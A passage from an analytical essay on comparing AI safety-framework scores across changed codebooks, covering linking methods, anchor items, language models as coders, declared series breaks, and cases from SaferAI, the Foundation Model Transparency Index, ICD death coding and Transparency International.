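| All 14 scored in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The nine that the researchers scored again, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 scored in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

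So about 11 of the 17 points come from the change in membership. The newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5. The remaining 6 points are an average over nine companies that moved in very different ways:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
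| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |

Seven of the nine scores fell, though a footnote in the 2025 paper lists only six, omitting AI21 Labs. One passage in the paper gives different scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28), but only the figures above reproduce the published mean.

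The last column matters because companies wrote all the reports in 2024, but the researchers prepared some of them in 2025, and those scored about half as much as the companies' own. Some of that gap exists because less open companies are less likely to take part. On six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. This gap is smaller than the one in total scores, so how the evidence was gathered probably explains much of the rest.

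The scores of the seven companies other than Anthropic and Mistral fell by an average of only 1.9 points. That average depends heavily on IBM, and the median change is −6. Mistral's fall is especially hard to interpret because the researchers scored an openly released model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

Some of the new indicators are stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimized for in the later stages of training. Others are more lenient. A company now needs to name only its five largest data sources, and it can get credit for saying that a supplier holds the information it lacks. Without re-scoring, nobody can tell which effect is larger, so the 6 points could overstate or understate how much these nine companies changed.

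Wan and colleagues did not re-score the 2024 reports. They compared disclosures on the unchanged indicators in words, without publishing a total. They give several clear examples of companies disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta had said that it used 16,000 of a particular Nvidia chip, but a year later it gave only the type of chip.

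An outsider could do part of the missing re-scoring. The Foundation Model Transparency Index repository contains the 2024 indicators, scores and company reports under a license that permits reuse. Applying the 36 derived indicators to nine old reports would take 324 judgments, about a quarter of the 1,300 that the researchers made in 2025. Together with the nine unchanged indicators, these would allow a like-for-like comparison on 45 of the 100 indicators.

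The 2024 reports are harder to re-score on the 55 new indicators, because companies wrote them to answer the 2024 questions. A company that said nothing about its use of synthetic data, for example, may not have been asked about it. Re-scoring suits safety frameworks better, because companies didn't write them as replies to a questionnaire.

### New items and old texts

Even so, an old framework will usually get zero on an item about a danger that nobody was discussing when the framework was written. Suppose a new codebook gives 80% of the weight to long-standing subjects and 20% to a newly recognized danger. The old text averages 50 on the long-standing subjects and 0 on the new danger, for a total of 40. The new text averages 45 and 40, for a total of 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 40 = 44. The company appears to have made progress even though it weakened its commitments on the long-standing subjects.

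The zero is fair if the reader wants to know how well the company's text covered the dangers we now recognize. But a gain that comes entirely from a new topic will mislead a reader who wants to know whether companies are loosening their commitments.

One remedy is to give each item a starting date, after which a well-informed company could reasonably have addressed the danger, and to publish a second total that excludes the item for earlier texts. Scorers need separate codes for "absent" and "too early to expect." In 2024, several companies asked Bommasani and colleagues to mark indicators as not applicable, but the index allowed only zero or one. Choosing the dates also involves judgment, so scorers should fix them before scoring anything.

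Retiring old items can do more harm than adding new ones. If scorers dropped the item on pausing development because hardly any company still promises to pause, and then re-scored the archive, Anthropic's early policy would lose its credit for the pledge and the series would no longer show the company's retreat. Scorers should retire an item only if it no longer bears on risk, never because companies have stopped satisfying it. The risk of erasing a retreat is also the best reason to keep publishing the old series.

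### Coders who know what happened next

A coder who reads Anthropic's 2023 policy today probably knows that the company later dropped its pledge to pause. That knowledge could lower the score if the coder decides the promise was never very firm, or raise it if the promise seems impressive beside the weaker text that replaced it.

Coders can legitimately use some hindsight when re-scoring an old version. If a company uses a vague exception, coders learn that the exception was wider than it looked, and a lower score may then be a better reading of the same words. But lowering the score merely because the company broke its promise would be a mistake, since even a firm promise can be broken. A workable test is whether a careful reader could have pointed to the weakness in the text on the day it was published.

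Researchers can measure how much hindsight affects scores. They could recruit people who read contracts for a living and don't follow AI to score the old versions, tell a random half what each company did later, and compare the two groups' scores. If the difference is small compared with the changes in scores over time, hindsight isn't a serious problem. If it is large, the researchers should use the scores from the group that wasn't told.

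Missing evidence is harder to fix. To repeat SaferAI's 2024 ratings exactly, coders would need every public document behind them as it stood that October, but companies edit and delete web pages. A codebook that relies only on the framework's text avoids most of this problem. Bommasani and colleagues instead gave points only for explicit statements in the published reports, so that anyone could later score a developer in the same way. Scorers who start saving everything now will have a good archive in a few years, but they can't recover earlier pages that nobody saved.

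### Language models as coders

Language models could remove the main practical obstacle to re-scoring. In an afternoon, a model can apply 65 criteria to every published framework, and it can do so again whenever the codebook changes. Fatigue doesn't affect its scoring, and if the model and instructions stay the same, scoring standards shouldn't drift from one year to the next.

Keeping the model and prompt the same is difficult. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) tested several common ways of instructing a model and found that they could lead to different codings. It also warns that other researchers can't replicate a result once the provider has withdrawn the model. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), even small revisions to a prompt may substantially change a model's behavior.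 *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) points out that providers can also update a model without notice.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is manageable. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reworded its instructions in several equivalent ways and found that smaller models sometimes reversed their answers, while larger ones were highly stable and the overall patterns held. But that study asked models how they would vote on parliamentary motions, which is a different task from judging whether a safeguard is "partially" or "moderately" described.

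When the model used for scoring changes, it is best to treat this as a change of coders and re-score everything. Suppose one model gives a company's old framework 50, and its replacement gives the new framework 54. The score appears to have risen by 4 points, but if the replacement gives the old framework 57, the like-for-like change is a fall of 3. This check would take human coders weeks, but it takes very little time with a model, so it should not be skipped.

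*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* offers a good template because it also scores political documents, namely party manifestos from the 2024 European elections. It uses a panel of several models, fixes a dated version of each, and gives them all the same prompt and text. Where the models disagree, it treats the score as uncertain. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) adds a sensible standard for repeat runs. Because a model's output varies by chance, a replication should recover the same distribution of results rather than identical answers. Framework scorers could run each item perhaps twenty times and publish the spread.

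Models can agree and still be wrong, so human coders still need to check a sample. For the transparency index, Wan and colleagues had an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 look for evidence about six companies, alongside their own search. On average, the agent found information the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on 8. It did worst on questions about data and computing, which require close reading of a few long documents. There it added something on 0.5 indicators per company and missed something on 2.8. Scoring a framework is also mostly close reading. These figures are probably out of date because newer models are far more capable, but switching to a better coder can also shift a series of scores.

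Models are also subject to hindsight bias. The training data of a model trained on the internet up to 2026 probably includes both the frameworks and news about what followed. An older model avoids this problem if its training ended before those events. Researchers who want to use such a model as a coder should save a copy of one with public weights, which also protects them from a provider's updates.

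The last problem is that the companies under assessment make many of the best models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used Claude to gather evidence about Anthropic, although humans decided every published score. A scorer who lets models assign the scores should use models from several developers and check whether each model favors its own developer.

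## The case for linking old and new scores statistically

Re-scoring sixty framework versions on SaferAI's 65 criteria would take 3,900 judgments. With linking, researchers re-score only a sample under the new codebook, perhaps twelve texts that already have old scores, and work out how the old and new scores correspond. They then convert every other old score by formula. This takes 780 new judgments, however large the archive is.

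Linking can also make scores such as SaferAI's 2024 ratings, which may no longer be reproducible, comparable with newer ones. If enough of the original evidence survives to score some companies under both sets of rules, researchers can use those scores to estimate a conversion and apply it to the other ratings. The same calculation shows how precise the conversion is, so researchers can publish a margin of error with every converted score.

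### Ratio splicing and the recoding of American deaths

The simplest link multiplies every old score by the same number:

converted score = old score × (new mean ÷ old mean)

Suppose twelve texts average 20 under the old codebook and 30 under the new one. The ratio is 1.5, so an old score of 34 becomes 51.

American health statisticians used this method in 1999, when the country moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. The new revision had about 8,000 categories instead of 5,000 and changed some rules for choosing the underlying cause of a death. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) measured the effect in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* by taking 1996 death certificates already coded under the ninth revision and recoding them under the tenth. Their preliminary sample covered 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690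 deaths. For each cause, they divided the number of deaths under the new revision by the number under the old one to get a comparability ratio.

| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Septicemia | 1.1949 | Coders now choose it over pneumonia when a certificate lists both |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders more often treat pneumonia as a result of another condition |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | It now includes most deaths formerly coded as presenile dementia |
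| Cancer | 1.0068 | Deaths moving in and out of the category nearly cancel |

The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* shows how to use the ratios. The state recorded 317 deaths from septicemia in 1998. Multiplying by the ratio of 1.19 gives about 377, the figure to compare with the 1999 count. Without the adjustment, Wisconsin might have reported an increase of 60 deaths that came entirely from the new rules.

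A ratio can get a total right and still be wrong about individual cases. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* used 2,296,922 deaths with both codes to estimate sensitivity, roughly the share of deaths in a category that stay there under the other revision. Sensitivity ranged from 0.26 to 1.00. Errors in individual cases may not matter much for national death counts, but readers of framework scores usually want to know about one company.

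Ratios also go out of date. After 1996, doctors wrote phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on more death certificates. Coders using the ninth revision counted these deaths as presenile dementia, while coders using the tenth count them as Alzheimer's disease. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the Alzheimer's ratio had therefore risen from 1.55 to at least 1.69 by 1998, and perhaps to 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999. The same could happen with safety frameworks if a new codebook scores "may" lower than the old one did. A ratio calculated from texts that mostly use "will" would then be wrong for texts that mostly use "may".

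Even a small coding convention can change the ratio. The ratio for motor vehicle accidents rose from 0.8527 to 0.9754 solely because American officials decided to count highway accidents as motor vehicle accidents even if the certificate didn't mention a motor. Framework scorers should settle such conventions before they calculate a link.

### Linear linking

With a ratio, a text that scored zero under the old codebook must score zero under the new one, which is unlikely if the new codebook has items on extra subjects. A ratio also stretches the gaps between companies by the same factor as the mean. Linear linking avoids both problems by matching the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, as well as the mean. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives the formula:

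converted score = new mean + (new standard deviation ÷ old standard deviation) × (old score − old mean)

Suppose the twelve texts have a standard deviation of 8 under the old codebook and 10 under the new one. An old score of 34 is 14 points above the old mean, so it converts to 30 + (10 ÷ 8) × 14 = 47.5, where 30 is the new mean. The ratio method gave 51. The two methods would agree for every score only if the new standard deviation were 12, which is 1.5 times the old one.

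Moses distinguishes this kind of alignment from prediction, in which researchers also multiply the slope by the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the correlation is 0.9, the predicted score is 30 + 0.9 × 17.5 = 45.75. This is lower than the aligned score of 47.5 because a text that scores far from the average under one codebook usually scores a little closer to the average under another.

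The choice of formula can decide whether a company seems to have improved. Suppose its old framework scored 34 under the old codebook and its new framework scores 46 under the new one:

| Method | Old framework, converted | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 34 | +12 |
| Ratio | 51 | −5 |
| Linear link | 47.5 | −1.5 |
| Prediction | 45.75 | +0.25 |

Prediction gives the best guess for a single missing score, but it is a poor basis for a long series. Predicting the old score back from 45.75 gives about 31, not the original 34. After three changes of codebook, each with a correlation of 0.9, a leading company would keep only 73% of its lead over the average, measured in standard deviations. A linear link avoids both problems, so it is the better default for a published series.

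### What a dozen texts can support

The standard error of a linear link, which is the typical error from using a limited sample, grows as scores move away from the mean. When researchers score the same n texts under both codebooks and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, it is approximately:

standard error = new standard deviation × √[(1 − r) × (2 + (1 + r)z²) ÷ n]

Here r is the correlation and z is the distance of the old score from the old mean, counted in old standard deviations. With twelve texts and a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives:

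| Old score | Ratio conversion | Linear conversion | Standard error of the linear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 1.3 |
| 34 | 51 | 47.5 | 2.6 |
| 44 | 66 | 60 | 4.0 |

The error doubles between 20 and 34 because a small error in the slope has a larger effect farther from the mean. Even these figures assume that a straight line still fits outside the range of the sample. That assumption eventually fails, since an old score of 80 would convert to 105 on a scale that stops at 100. This matters for SaferAI's ratings because the best company currently scores 34%, and any much stronger framework would score above the range of the texts used for the link.

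These standard errors cover only the uncertainty in the line. Individual texts also scatter around it, by about 4.4 points in this example, and adding more texts to the sample doesn't reduce that scatter. Together, these give a 95% range of about 12 points either side of the predicted score for a single text with an old score of 34, so the company in the example could have improved or declined substantially. For comparison, xAI's published score fell by 2 points after a rewrite that plainly weakened its framework.

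Averages are more reliable because the scatter partly cancels. If another dozen old texts averaged near 20, the range for that average would be about 4 points either side. Twelve double-scored texts might therefore be enough to detect a 5-point drop in the industry average, but not to identify which companies caused it.

All this assumes that the twelve texts are independent. If they are three versions each from four companies, they provide less evidence, because successive versions share most of their wording. For example, if the deviations of one company's versions from the line have a correlation of 0.7, the twelve texts provide only as much evidence as 12 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 5 independent ones, and the standard errors in the table rise by about half. Copying between companies reduces the evidence further. If five companies use the same sentence about outside testing, coders learn little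 more from scoring it five times than from scoring it once.

Researchers can't fix this with a better sampling design. Moses notes that having the same people take both tests already requires relatively few people, and scoring the same texts with both codebooks is the equivalent.

### Anchor items and how they fail

Sometimes nobody has scored any text under both codebooks, but some items appear unchanged in both. Researchers can use these anchor items to connect the two waves. In the following example, the standard deviation is 8 for the old totals and 10 for everything else:

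| | Mean on anchor items | Mean total |
|---|---|---|
| Old texts, old codebook | 25 | 20 |
| New texts, new codebook | 29 | 34 |

The mean total rose by 14 points, but the mean on the anchor items rose by only 4. To convert an old total of 34, researchers first find the matching anchor score among the old texts, which is 25 + (10 ÷ 8) × 14 = 42.5. They then find the total that matches 42.5 among the new texts, which is 34 + (42.5 − 29) = 47.5. The same method converts the old mean total of 20 to 30, so about 10 of the 14 points come from the change in codebook and 4 from changes in the texts.

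Moses warns that the quality of such a link depends on how well the anchor represents both tests. The AI Safety Index has an excellent anchor, since it kept all its old indicators in 2026. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has only 9 unchanged indicators out of 100, and these may not represent the other 91.

Coder drift can also change the meaning of an anchor item. In 2024, coders might have given 75% for a promise to invite outside testers. By 2027, they might expect the company to name the testers and publish their findings, and give the same promise 50%. Researchers can look for such shifts in three steps:

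1. Compare old and new texts that have similar scores on the other anchor items. If nine items rose by 3 to 5 points and one fell by 20, that item needs checking.
2. Check the suspect item with hidden repeat scoring. If an old passage that used to get 75% now gets 50%, the coders are reading the item differently. If it still gets 75%, the companies' texts have changed.
3. If the meaning has shifted, remove the item from the anchor, recalculate the link and publish the results with and without it.

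The second step is necessary because the statistics can't distinguish an item that has become harder to score well on from a real retreat by companies. Suppose most companies dropped their pledges to pause development. Scores on the pause item would fall while the other anchor items held steady, and an automatic check would flag it. If researchers then removed it from the anchor, the link would adjust for the lower totals as if a stricter codebook had caused them, and the converted series would hide the retreat.

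### A model of underlying strength

Latent-trait models, which testing companies use widely, treat every score as evidence of something that nobody can observe directly. Here that would be a text's underlying strength, written θ. Each item has a difficulty, b. In the simplest version, the probability that a text satisfies an item is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A text whose strength equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of satisfying that item. The chance rises to 73% if the strength is one unit above the difficulty and falls to 12% if it is two units below. Promising to run some safety tests would probably be an easy item, and letting an outside body block a release would be a hard one. For an item with several scoring levels, the model uses a separate difficulty for each step from one level to the next.

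Researchers fit the model to the scores from both waves together, requiring each anchor item to have the same difficulty in both. This puts all the texts and items on one scale. For a text of any given strength, they can then add up the weighted expected item scores to get its expected total under either codebook. Matching the totals expected at the same strength converts scores from one codebook to the other. The model can also handle texts that lack scores on some items and adjust for strict or lenient coders.

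But the model needs a lot of data. For SaferAI's seven-level scale, it has to estimate six difficulties for each of 65 criteria and a strength for each of twelve companies, which makes 402 quantities from 780 scores. If all twelve companies get 0% on a criterion, the scores show only that the criterion is very hard. The model also can't make scores from very different codebooks comparable. According to a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2025), no equating procedure works adequately when tests differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability, though many practitioners expect these models to.

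### How V-Dem connects its coders

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project uses a latent-trait model to combine its coders' judgments. Over 5,000 experts have rated countries on matters such as electoral violence, and the project aims for at least five experts per country on each question. Most experts rate only one country, so one expert's "somewhat" may mean the same as another's "not really". The model estimates each expert's reliability and standards along with the country's underlying condition (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*). *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

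The model can compare experts' standards only if some experts rate the same things, so V-Dem arranges this in several ways. Bridge coders rate at least one additional country over a long period. Coppedge and colleagues count 600 bridge coders in one passage and 700 in another, and say each covers 2.5 countries on average. Another 350 experts rated several countries for a short period, usually a single date. Historians who rate the years before 1900 also rate about the first twenty years after 1900, so their scores overlap with those of the experts on the modern period.

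V-Dem also uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases that any expert can rate. The first batch, in 2015–16, had 116 vignettes for 31 questions and went to 599 experts from 94 countries. The next had 224 vignettes for 66 questions and went to 1,400 experts from 174 countries. Vignettes now cover nearly every question that experts answer.

Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that even this much bridge coding does not make countries fully comparable. They therefore treat a run of years in which no expert changed a rating as a single year, which gives the bridge coders more influence on the results. If hundreds of bridge coders aren't enough for V-Dem, a link based on a dozen frameworks deserves some suspicion. But framework scorers have an easier job in one respect. Every coder can be a bridge coder, because one person can read every published framework, while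 nobody can be an expert on 182 countries.

V-Dem mainly links different people's answers to the same question, so it is a better precedent for correcting differences between coders than for converting scores between codebooks. Vignettes could help with both. Researchers could write a passage in which a company promises to stop training when a model crosses a danger threshold, unless its chief executive approves an exception in writing, and ask coders to score it under each codebook. They could write hundreds of these, including some with commitments far stronger than any real framework's, and no coder would recognize the company. But invented passages may be tidier than real ones, and a short vignette doesn't test whether coders find an exception elsewhere in a long framework.

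### The conditions for equating

Psychometricians call a link between two scores "equating" only if the scores can be used interchangeably. Dorans and Holland (2000) examined what this requires in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, and *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* lists their five requirements. The tests must measure the same construct, meaning the same underlying quality, and be equally reliable. The conversion between scores must be symmetrical and stable across groups. It should also make no difference to a person which test they take. Moses, drawing on Dorans and Holland and on a standard textbook by Kolen and Brennan, adds that both tests should be given under the same conditions, and treats the requirements as ideals that real tests rarely meet in full.

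Safety frameworks have most trouble with the first condition. Scores from two codebooks can correlate strongly even if the codebooks measure different things. Suppose scores depend mainly on detail under the old codebook and mainly on firm promises under the new one. Companies that take frameworks seriously may do well on both, so the scores would correlate strongly across companies. But a company can add detail while softening its promises, as Google DeepMind did when it covered more dangers in less binding language. Its score might then rise under the old codebook and fall under the new one. A ratio or linear link can't reproduce this, because it always converts a higher old score into a higher new score. Using one means assuming that the two codebooks agree on which of two texts is stronger. That assumption matters because readers of these scores mostly want to know whether a company's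 new text is stronger than its old one.

Unequal reliability distorts the slope of the link. Suppose one coder scored the old wave and three scored the new one. Random error might then account for 25% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the old scores but only 4% in the new ones. Removing that error reduces the old standard deviation from 8 to 6.9 and the new one from 10 to 9.8, which raises the slope from 1.25 to 1.41. A text whose true old score was 34 should then convert to about 49.8 instead of 47.5. Having the same number of coders score each sampled text under both codebooks would reduce this problem, though a vaguer codebook may still produce less reliable scores.

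Symmetry is the easiest condition to meet, because researchers only have to choose a formula that works equally well in both directions, such as a ratio or linear link rather than a prediction. But companies will still care which codebook is used if the new one values something they do unusually well or badly.

Stability across groups is harder to check. The CDC warns that comparability ratios for the whole American population may not suit particular ages, races or sexes, because these groups die of different things. Framework scorers might have a similar problem with companies that wrote frameworks voluntarily and companies that wrote them to comply with a law. Suppose an old score of 24 converts to 38 in the first group, 32 in the second and 35 overall. Dorans and Holland square each group's difference from the overall conversion, average the squares and take the square root, which gives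 3 points here. Using the overall link would score the first group 3 points too low and the second 3 points too high. With only six texts in each group, though, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 5 points between the two conversions, so researchers would struggle to show whether the link is stable.

### Linking items instead of totals

Defenders of linking can accept most of these objections and reply that nobody needs to convert total scores. If the scorers published item scores, anyone can recalculate the totals under new weights, and unchanged items can keep their scores unless coders have started applying them differently. Only the reworded items then need statistical linking, and it is much more plausible that two versions of an item on external testing measure the same thing than that two whole codebooks do.

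To link a reworded item, researchers score a sample of passages with both wordings and record how the levels correspond. Of the passages that scored 50% under the old wording, 70% might still score 50% under the new one, while the rest score 25%. An old score of 50% would then convert to 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 25 = 42.5%. Researchers repeat this for every level and then recalculate the total with the new weights.

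The resulting totals can be far more precise. Suppose ten of SaferAI's 65 criteria are reworded, each counts for about 1.5% of the total, and each converted score has a typical error of 15 points. If the errors are independent, the total has a typical error of about 0.7 points and a 95% range of about 1.4 points either side, compared with 12 when the total is converted directly. If the errors all went in the same direction, the total would be wrong by about 2.3 points, which is still much better than direct conversion.

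Researchers have to match items by content, because items with similar labels may differ in scope. *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*, by Miniño and Anderson, gives the example of an old category that combined accidents with adverse effects, which a newer list separates. Dividing the new count of accidents by the old combined count would mix a change of category with a change in coding rules. Miniño and Anderson avoided this by working out which old codes belonged in each new category before calculating any ratios.

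Entirely new items have no old scores to link. For the 55 new indicators in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a formula could only estimate a company's earlier scores from how open it was about other things, so researchers would have to go back to the old documents.

Linking items also saves only part of the work of rescoring. For example, an archive might hold 24 old texts, and a revised codebook might have 50 unchanged items, 10 reworded ones and 5 new ones. Scoring the new items takes 120 judgments with or without linking. Linking the reworded items through twelve double-scored texts takes another 120, while scoring them in all 24 texts takes 240. Linking therefore saves 120 judgments but adds uncertainty. That saving is too small to justify the uncertainty when the old texts are available and a coder or a language model can reread them. Linking makes more sense for an archive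 of hundreds of texts, or for old scores whose evidence has partly disappeared.

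## The case for declaring a break and listing changes provision by provision

Researchers can't calculate a link if nobody has scored any text under both codebooks and no item survived the revision. Suppose readers had only the invented developer's published scores, 40 and 46. The new text's score under the old codebook could be anything from 0 to 100, so the text effect could be anything from −40 to +60. Drawing a line from 40 to 46 on a chart fills this gap with an assumption that readers can't distinguish from the evidence.

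Scorers can instead publish both scores with a declared break between them, and add a dated list of the provisions the company changed. One entry might record Google DeepMind's change from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary" in its sentence on safety cases. Anyone can check that entry against the two versions of the framework without trusting a codebook or a statistical model.

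Readers can also learn more from a claim about one provision than from a ranking. In July 2026, as Axios noted, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the AI Safety Index, even though it had weakened or voided its pledge to pause.

### SaferAI's change of method

SaferAI changed nearly everything about its ratings between October 2024 and July 2025:

| | October 2024 | July 2025 onward |
|---|---|---|
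| Scale | 0 to 5 | 0% to 100% |
| Evidence | All public documents | Safety frameworks only |
| Dimensions | Three, without internal governance | Four, including governance |
| Criteria | Less detailed | 65 weighted criteria |

Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported the first ratings on their original scale. Anthropic led the six companies with 2.2 out of 5, and xAI came last with 0. When TIME covered the second round in July 2025, it gave the earlier scores for xAI and Meta as percentages, which made the two rounds look like one series:

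| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0% | 18% | +18 |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | +8 |
| Google DeepMind | About 28% | 20% | About −8 |
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% | −9 |

The 44% is Anthropic's score of 2.2 out of 5. The 28% comes from Semafor's remark that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in the first round.

The two gains are easier to interpret than the losses. Under the newer rules, a company without a framework scores 0% on every criterion. xAI had not published even a draft in October 2024, and Meta's framework came out only in February 2025. Both would have scored 0% in 2024 under the newer rules, so the like-for-like gains are 18 points for xAI and 22 for Meta. The published figures understate Meta's gain by 14 points because Meta received credit for other documents under the 2024 rules.

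This shortcut doesn't work for Google DeepMind, which already had a framework in 2024. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google DeepMind scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments. The new rule on evidence, which stopped counting research papers, may explain much of the fall. Google DeepMind complained that the ratings didn't cover all its safety efforts.

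Meta may well have "leapfrogged" Google DeepMind in 2025, as Semafor put it, because the newer ratings include governance, which SaferAI didn't score in 2024. In the scores that Stelling and colleagues published in March 2026, Meta's whole lead over Google DeepMind comes from governance, and both companies average 23.3% on the other three dimensions. Without governance, OpenAI would also overtake Anthropic, by 32.7% to 29.3%. These scores are later than the ones Semafor reported, so they don't prove that governance caused the 2025 change.

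The two news reports also treated the change of method differently. TIME passed on SaferAI's explanation that a more detailed methodology accounted for some of the differences. That was correct, but TIME didn't mention the narrower evidence or the new scale, and it couldn't tell readers how many points the change of method accounted for. Semafor wrote that SaferAI "ran the same analysis" in October 2024 on the companies' previous frameworks, but the analysis was different, and xAI and Meta had no previous frameworks. A reader of Semafor would have taken the two rounds for a continuous series.

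### Anthropic's fall

Anthropic's apparent fall of 9 points has at least three possible causes. One is that Anthropic rewrote its policy on October 15, 2024, two weeks after SaferAI released its first ratings. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new version as "more flexible and nuanced" and listed new capability thresholds among its improvements. SaferAI disagreed and lowered Anthropic's score before the end of the month, in an article on its website called *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Update Makes a Step Backwards*.

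That comparison is better evidence than the 9 points, because only a few weeks separated the two ratings and SaferAI presumably used the same method for both. It also complicates the later comparison, because Anthropic had two different ratings from October 2024. Its fall by July 2025 would be smaller if measured from the second one.

Another cause is a rewrite in May 2025, when, according to TIME, Anthropic removed commitments on insider threats (staff who might steal or misuse a model) days before it released its Claude 4 models. Those commitments would have applied to models this capable. Campos called this a "very bad process". His objection is partly about the timing, which readers can see in a dated list of changes but not in a score.

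The third cause is SaferAI's new codebook. Nobody has published a score for the May 2025 policy under the 2024 method, so we can't divide the 9 points among the three causes. We can still say that Anthropic made two rewrites in this period and that SaferAI criticized both.

### How Transparency International handled a break

The anti-corruption organization Transparency International has published its Corruption Perceptions Index since 1995. The index combines other organizations' ratings of how corrupt each country's public sector seems to be. Saisana and Saltelli (2012), in *Corruption Perceptions Index 2012 Statistical Assessment*, explain that the original method used only each country's rank in a source, not its rating.

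Ranks are a poor way to track change over time. In a simplified version with five countries, suppose the ranks are worth 9, 7, 5, 4 and 2 points. The third-placed country gets 5 points, and it still gets 5 if it greatly reduces corruption but remains third. If the country below overtakes it, its score drops to 4, even if nothing about the country has changed.

In 2012 Transparency International began using the ratings themselves. It converts each source to a common scale, on which higher scores mean less perceived corruption, and then averages the sources:

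score = 45 + 20 × (rating − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Transparency International (2021) says it keeps using the 2012 mean and standard deviation in later years. Suppose a source had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in 2012. A country rated 60 gets 45 + 20 × 1 = 65. If every country's rating later rises by 5, that country's score becomes 45 + 20 × 1.5 = 75. Had the organization used each year's own mean, the country would have stayed at 65 and the index would not have shown the worldwide improvement.

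Transparency International declared that scores from before 2012 are not comparable over time, rather than converting them. This rules out comparisons within the old period as well as across the break. It also moved from a 10-point scale to a 100-point one, which made it hard to mistake an old score for a new one.

People kept comparing the old scores anyway. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Pre-2012 CPI Scores Cannot Be Compared Across Time* (2014) criticized such comparisons in news articles and presentations two years after the change. It explained that a rise from 4.4 in 2002 to 4.9 in 2005 didn't show that perceived corruption had fallen. A week later, the same blog's *Post-2012 CPI Scores Can't Be Compared Across Time, Either* (2014) argued that the new series was no better. Declaring a break doesn't guarantee that the scores after it are comparable with one another, so scorers have to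 establish that separately.

A break can also affect only part of an index. Transparency International said in its 2017 guidance that a new source and a new way of filling gaps in the data meant that scores from individual sources could not be compared with those from before 2016, but it still treated the overall scores as comparable. A framework scorer could similarly declare a break in governance scores alone, but would have to show that the change hardly affected the total score.

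### Rules for publishing a break

Official statisticians have standard ways to mark breaks. SDMX (2025), an international standard for exchanging statistics, assigns the code B to a break in a time series. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, puts a "b" beside the figure in its databases and a vertical bar in its publications. The European Central Bank's data portal (ECB) has a separate field for a "pre-break value", which is the figure for the same period under the old method. Scorers of safety frameworks could adapt these practices into six rules:

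1. **Mark the score itself.** Transparency International's warning was clear, but people who copied a number from a table could leave it behind. A letter beside the number is harder to lose.
2. **Don't join the lines.** A chart should have a visible gap, and a table shouldn't print a change across it. Nor should anyone convert old scores to the new scale by simple arithmetic, because turning 2.2 out of 5 into 44% makes the numbers look comparable without making them so.
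3. **Name the cause.** The Scottish Government's *Guide to basic quality assurance in statistics* tells statisticians to investigate discontinuities and explain them. It lists causes such as a new method, new question wording and a new contractor. New Zealand's guidance on data.govt.nz likewise requires an explanation. SaferAI would have helped readers more in July 2025 by announcing that research papers no longer counted than by calling its method more detailed.
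4. **Publish an overlap if one exists.** Even a few texts scored under both codebooks let readers see roughly how much the revision matters.
5. **Number the codebook and the texts.** The SDMX list of codes has gone through six numbered versions since 2009, with a short note on what changed in each. A score should carry both numbers, so that readers know which rules produced it and which document it describes.
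6. **Keep old releases available.** Otherwise outsiders can't check the reason for the break or repair it later by re-scoring the old texts.

For the invented developer, the published table would look like this:

| Wave | Framework | Codebook | Score | Same text, old codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 1 | Version 1 | 40 | |
| 2 | Version 2 | Version 2 | 46 b | 34 |

The 34 corresponds to the ECB's pre-break value. Readers can see from it that the new framework is weaker by the old standard, even though the scorers have declared a break. If nobody has calculated this figure, the last column stays empty and readers know that the direction of change is uncertain.

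### Making a list of changes

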